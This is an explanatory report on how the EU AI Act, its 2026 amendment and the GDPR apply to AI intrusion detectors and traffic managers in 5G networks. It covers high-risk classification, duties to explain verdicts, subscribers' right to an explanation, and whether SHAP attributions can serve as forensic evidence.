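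## What do laws and standards require operators to explain?

EU law rarely requires operators to be able to show, months later, why an intrusion detector raised an alert, though they can do so if they keep the model version, background data and settings behind each explanation. The AI Act, the main relevant law, places detailed duties on high-risk AI systems and few on others, and most intrusion detectors are probably not high-risk. Data-protection law may give subscribers a better claim to an explanation when software cuts them off without human review.

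The AI Act also covers non-EU suppliers that sell AI systems in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A British or American vendor that offers a detector to an EU operator therefore has to check whether its product is high-risk.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The current dates for those rules are in the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

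| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and radio equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

No operator has to meet these requirements yet. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Annex III systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply. Monthly retraining probably doesn't change a detector's design. Letting it block traffic when it previously only raised alerts looks more like a significant change, though this matters only if the system is high-risk.

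### When is an AI system in a network high-risk?

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems that suppliers intend as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or utilities (water, gas, heating and electricity). Recital 55 describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, and excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, guide courts in interpreting it but aren't binding by themselves.

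The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these terms. They aren't binding either, and they were still a draft in September. McCann FitzGerald finds three conditions in them, all of which must hold:

- The supplier intends the system as a safety component.
- Its use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
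- The organisation that uses it is a "critical entity", a status that comes from a separate EU directive on resilience.

Because of the third condition, a national mobile operator and a factory with its own 5G network could run the same software under different rules. The supplier may not know which rules apply, because an operator can ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents without disclosing its status.

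The 2026 amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Under Recital 7 of the amending regulation, a safety function has to be part of the supplier's intended purpose. Functions that serve only performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation don't count.

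### A detector that only raises alerts

A detector that flags session-deletion floods and passes its alerts to an analyst serves only cybersecurity, so the exclusion in recital 55 should cover it. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, describes a closely similar system in the energy sector, which monitors traffic on a power grid's communication networks for anomalies and alerts security staff. The Commission puts this system outside the high-risk category because it serves only cybersecurity, and notes that it works independently of the systems that control the grid.

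The boundary is sometimes less clear. In another example, a system that detects anomalies in a grid's operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. One product could easily do both, and its classification might then depend on how the supplier describes it.

The Commission's only example of a high-risk AI system in digital infrastructure is one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An operator whose 5G core runs in such a centre might therefore depend on a high-risk fire alarm system while its intrusion detector is not classed as high-risk.

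### A detector that blocks traffic by itself

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that under the draft guidelines a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person is involved. Human oversight is a duty that applies to systems already classed as high-risk. By the same reasoning, a cybersecurity detector shouldn't become high-risk just because it acts on its verdicts without an analyst.

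Some of the Commission's examples suggest that an automatic blocker could be high-risk. A tool that warns a grid's control centre of likely outages is not high-risk, partly because it doesn't act by itself and a wrong warning doesn't cause an outage. An automatic blocker could cause an outage by mistaking planned maintenance for a flooding attack, and a subscriber who lost service might depend on a connected heart monitor.

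An automatic blocker is probably still not high-risk, because recital 55 excludes cybersecurity components and makes no exception for those that act automatically or do harm when they fail. But the Act's definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people, and a court ruling on a fatal outage might give that definition more weight than a recital. The question is therefore much less settled than for an alert-only detector.

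### A traffic manager that also detects attacks

An rApp that distributes radio capacity among users and also flags attacks doesn't serve solely cybersecurity purposes, so the exclusion in recital 55 doesn't apply. It doesn't solely optimise performance either, so it also falls outside the literal wording of recital 7. To be high-risk, it would still have to meet the definition of a safety component.

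Most traffic managers wouldn't meet it. The Commission lists tools that optimise a network or predict its load as examples of systems that are not high-risk. A system that handles capacity for emergency services is a harder case. The Commission treats a road-traffic system that controls traffic lights and communicates with road users as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. A radio traffic manager could do similar harm if it mistook an ambulance crew's devices for attackers and throttled them.

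The supplier's documents could decide such a case. According to Freshfields, a system's intended purpose follows from its instructions, marketing and technical documentation taken together, so a line in the terms of service ruling out high-risk uses isn't enough to exclude them. A promise in a brochure to keep emergency calls connected during an attack could be evidence of a safety function. An operator can also take on the supplier's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, for instance by putting an ordinary capacity optimiser in charge of a network slice for emergency services.

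Dividing the product into separate applications may not change how it is assessed, because the draft guidelines assess connected AI systems as a whole when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A regulator could reasonably treat XAInomaly's chain of three xApps as one system. Only a part that is separable and does purely procedural or preparatory work could be excluded.

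### Detectors inside regulated equipment

Equipment makers also have to check whether a detector is high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws, including the one on radio equipment. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. A detector added later by a software update or run as a remote service can also qualify.

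According to the European Commission's draft, the cybersecurity exclusion in recital 55 covers only critical infrastructure, so a cybersecurity component in a regulated product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. For example, a personal alarm for elderly people might connect over the mobile network and contain a detector that blocks suspicious outgoing messages. If the detector wrongly blocked a call for help, it would endanger the user. Whether the alarm is high-risk would then depend on whether it needs an independent assessment.

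The draft counts false alarms, missed detections, drift and late responses as possible failures, but it requires the danger to be more than theoretical. It excludes financial loss, minor service degradation and interference with other radio users. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a broader preliminary view, in which AI that provides cybersecurity in internet-connected devices is high-risk. The draft is narrower, and the Commission expects many smart home appliances to fall outside the high-risk category.

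### What would the supplier of a high-risk system have to explain?

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, expected accuracy, known risks and input data. According to a recital in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they should also describe measures that help users interpret the output.

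Article 14, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. They must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must give them the necessary training and authority.

Explaining each verdict is one way to make output interpretable, but neither article prescribes a method or sets a minimum for faithfulness or stability. A supplier could argue that a calibrated confidence score and a good manual are enough. A regulator could reply that overseers have little basis for overruling a verdict if they can't see which features drove it. The regulator's argument seems stronger for a system that treats individual devices differently, because a confidence score can't show why one device lost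 capacity and another didn't.

The required information about input data could be more useful to an analyst than feature attributions. For instance, an analyst who read in the manual that "Offset" was a record's position in a file would know that its high ranking for the 5G-NIDD detector wasn't evidence of an attack.

The duty to support awareness of automation bias is harder to meet with explanations alone. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts often accepted the AI agent's wrong verdicts even though they could view its reasons. A supplier would need to test whether its explanations help people notice wrong verdicts.

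If an xApp acts too fast for a human to approve its actions, its supplier could plausibly provide effective oversight by limiting what the xApp may do, making its actions expire automatically and providing a way to switch it off. An overseer can use these controls without an explanation of each verdict, although explanations of a sample of verdicts would help the overseer decide when to use them.

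### Can a subscriber demand an explanation for a block?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure.

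Article 86 therefore wouldn't help a subscriber in any of the three cases. The alert-only detector isn't high-risk, and the automatic blocker probably isn't. If the traffic manager were high-risk as a safety component of the network, it would fall under point 2, which the article excludes. The article doesn't apply to Annex I systems either, so the user of the personal alarm couldn't rely on it. But the subscriber could use it if the operator refused them a contract because of an AI credit score, since creditworthiness is a separate category in Annex III.

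Even where the right applies, an operator could satisfy it without feature attributions. It could write, for example, that software had classified the device's traffic as part of a flood, that no employee had reviewed the classification, and that the network had limited the device's connection requests for ten minutes, none of which a list of SHAP values would include.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may entitle the subscriber to more explanation. Its Article 22(1) concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the two articles together create a right to an explanation, and that Article 86 of the AI Act matters only where that right doesn't apply.

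Under the GDPR, a decision to block a phone is solely automated if the detector makes it alone, but not if an analyst reviews the alert and then decides. An operator could therefore avoid the GDPR duty by adding a real human review, although this wouldn't change the system's status under the AI Act. Having an analyst approve every block without looking at the evidence would be a weak defence.

The effect on the person also has to be serious. A ten-minute limit on connection requests probably isn't serious enough, but several days without mobile service might be, especially for someone who has no other way to call for help. The GDPR protects individuals, so a company whose factory sensors lose their connection couldn't use it to demand an explanation.

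A useful answer to a blocked subscriber would point to something they can check. The operator might say that the phone tried to register thousands of times in an hour, possibly because of an infected app. This is close to the evidence that analysts want. Most people would learn little from being told that "registration count" had an attribution of 2.4. The operator would have a reason to withhold the exact threshold, because an attacker who knew it could stay just below it.

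These rules may change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, reported on 1 July that a separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Governments had postponed a vote planned for 29 June because they disagreed about the proposal's content.

### Few of the supporting standards are ready

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a supplier follows one of these standards, its system is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

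European Parliament Research reports that one standard, on quality management for AI suppliers, was published in October 2026 and that the rest are still in development. No harmonised standard yet defines how interpretable a system's output must be or how to measure interpretability. Anyone who wants a minimum requirement for explanations has to set one, for instance by requiring tests of faithfulness and stability in a supplier's contract.

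Some researchers would go further than the law. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for 5G Security and Privacy* (2025), a review, argues that designers of 5G and 6G systems should treat explainability as a requirement from the start. It also suggests that the benefit of disclosure shrinks as designers reveal more of a model's internal workings, which would favour a duty to disclose a few relevant facts rather than everything about the model.

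### Can an attribution serve as evidence?

An operator that accuses someone of an attack may have to defend the detector's verdict before a court or an internal auditor. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, designed a detection system for this situation. They classify flows with XGBoost, explain each verdict with TreeSHAP, and try to follow existing standards for digital evidence. They describe the relevant requirements as follows:

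| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27037 | Handle the evidence without modifying it, and document its integrity |
| ISO/IEC 27041 | Use documented, validated and reproducible methods |
| ISO/IEC 27042 | Document the analysis, and make its output interpretable |

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and these three cover investigations in general, not AI explanations. To follow them, Vela and Pellicer keep the original recordings read-only and store a cryptographic fingerprint of each. They log every processing step with a timestamp and the fingerprints of its input and output. Another investigator could then repeat the analysis and check that nobody had altered the data.

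Vela and Pellicer want forensic reports to state that SHAP values don't establish causes and can't by themselves prove malicious intent, and to present the model's output as support for an expert's judgement.

Vela and Pellicer trained their detector on artificial flows, because training on original evidence may not be permitted, and tested it on real flows from three public datasets, none from a mobile network. Compared with training on real data, this lowered the F1 score from 0.97 to 0.96 on CIC-IDS-2017, and from 0.98 to 0.52 and 0.97 to 0.24 on the other two datasets. They attribute the large drops to a shortage of features and recommend at least 30, but the dataset with the score of 0.52 has 45. An operator would have to test the method on its own traffic before presenting any explanation from it.

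The paper's guide to interpreting the attributions also needs more work. Its sample sentence for a report describes a flow as consistent with data theft, but the detector only separates malicious from benign traffic, so its attributions can't identify the type of attack. In the guide, a high attribution for flow duration is a sign of persistent connections in password-guessing attacks and port scans, yet elsewhere the paper describes both attacks as consisting of short connections.

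This resembles the mistake language models made with ExAI5G's attributions, because a very short flow can also get a large positive SHAP value for duration. An expert witness who relied on the guide might tell a court that a flow was suspicious because it lasted so long, and the other side could refute this with the flow record. Vela and Pellicer haven't yet tested their method with practising forensic examiners.
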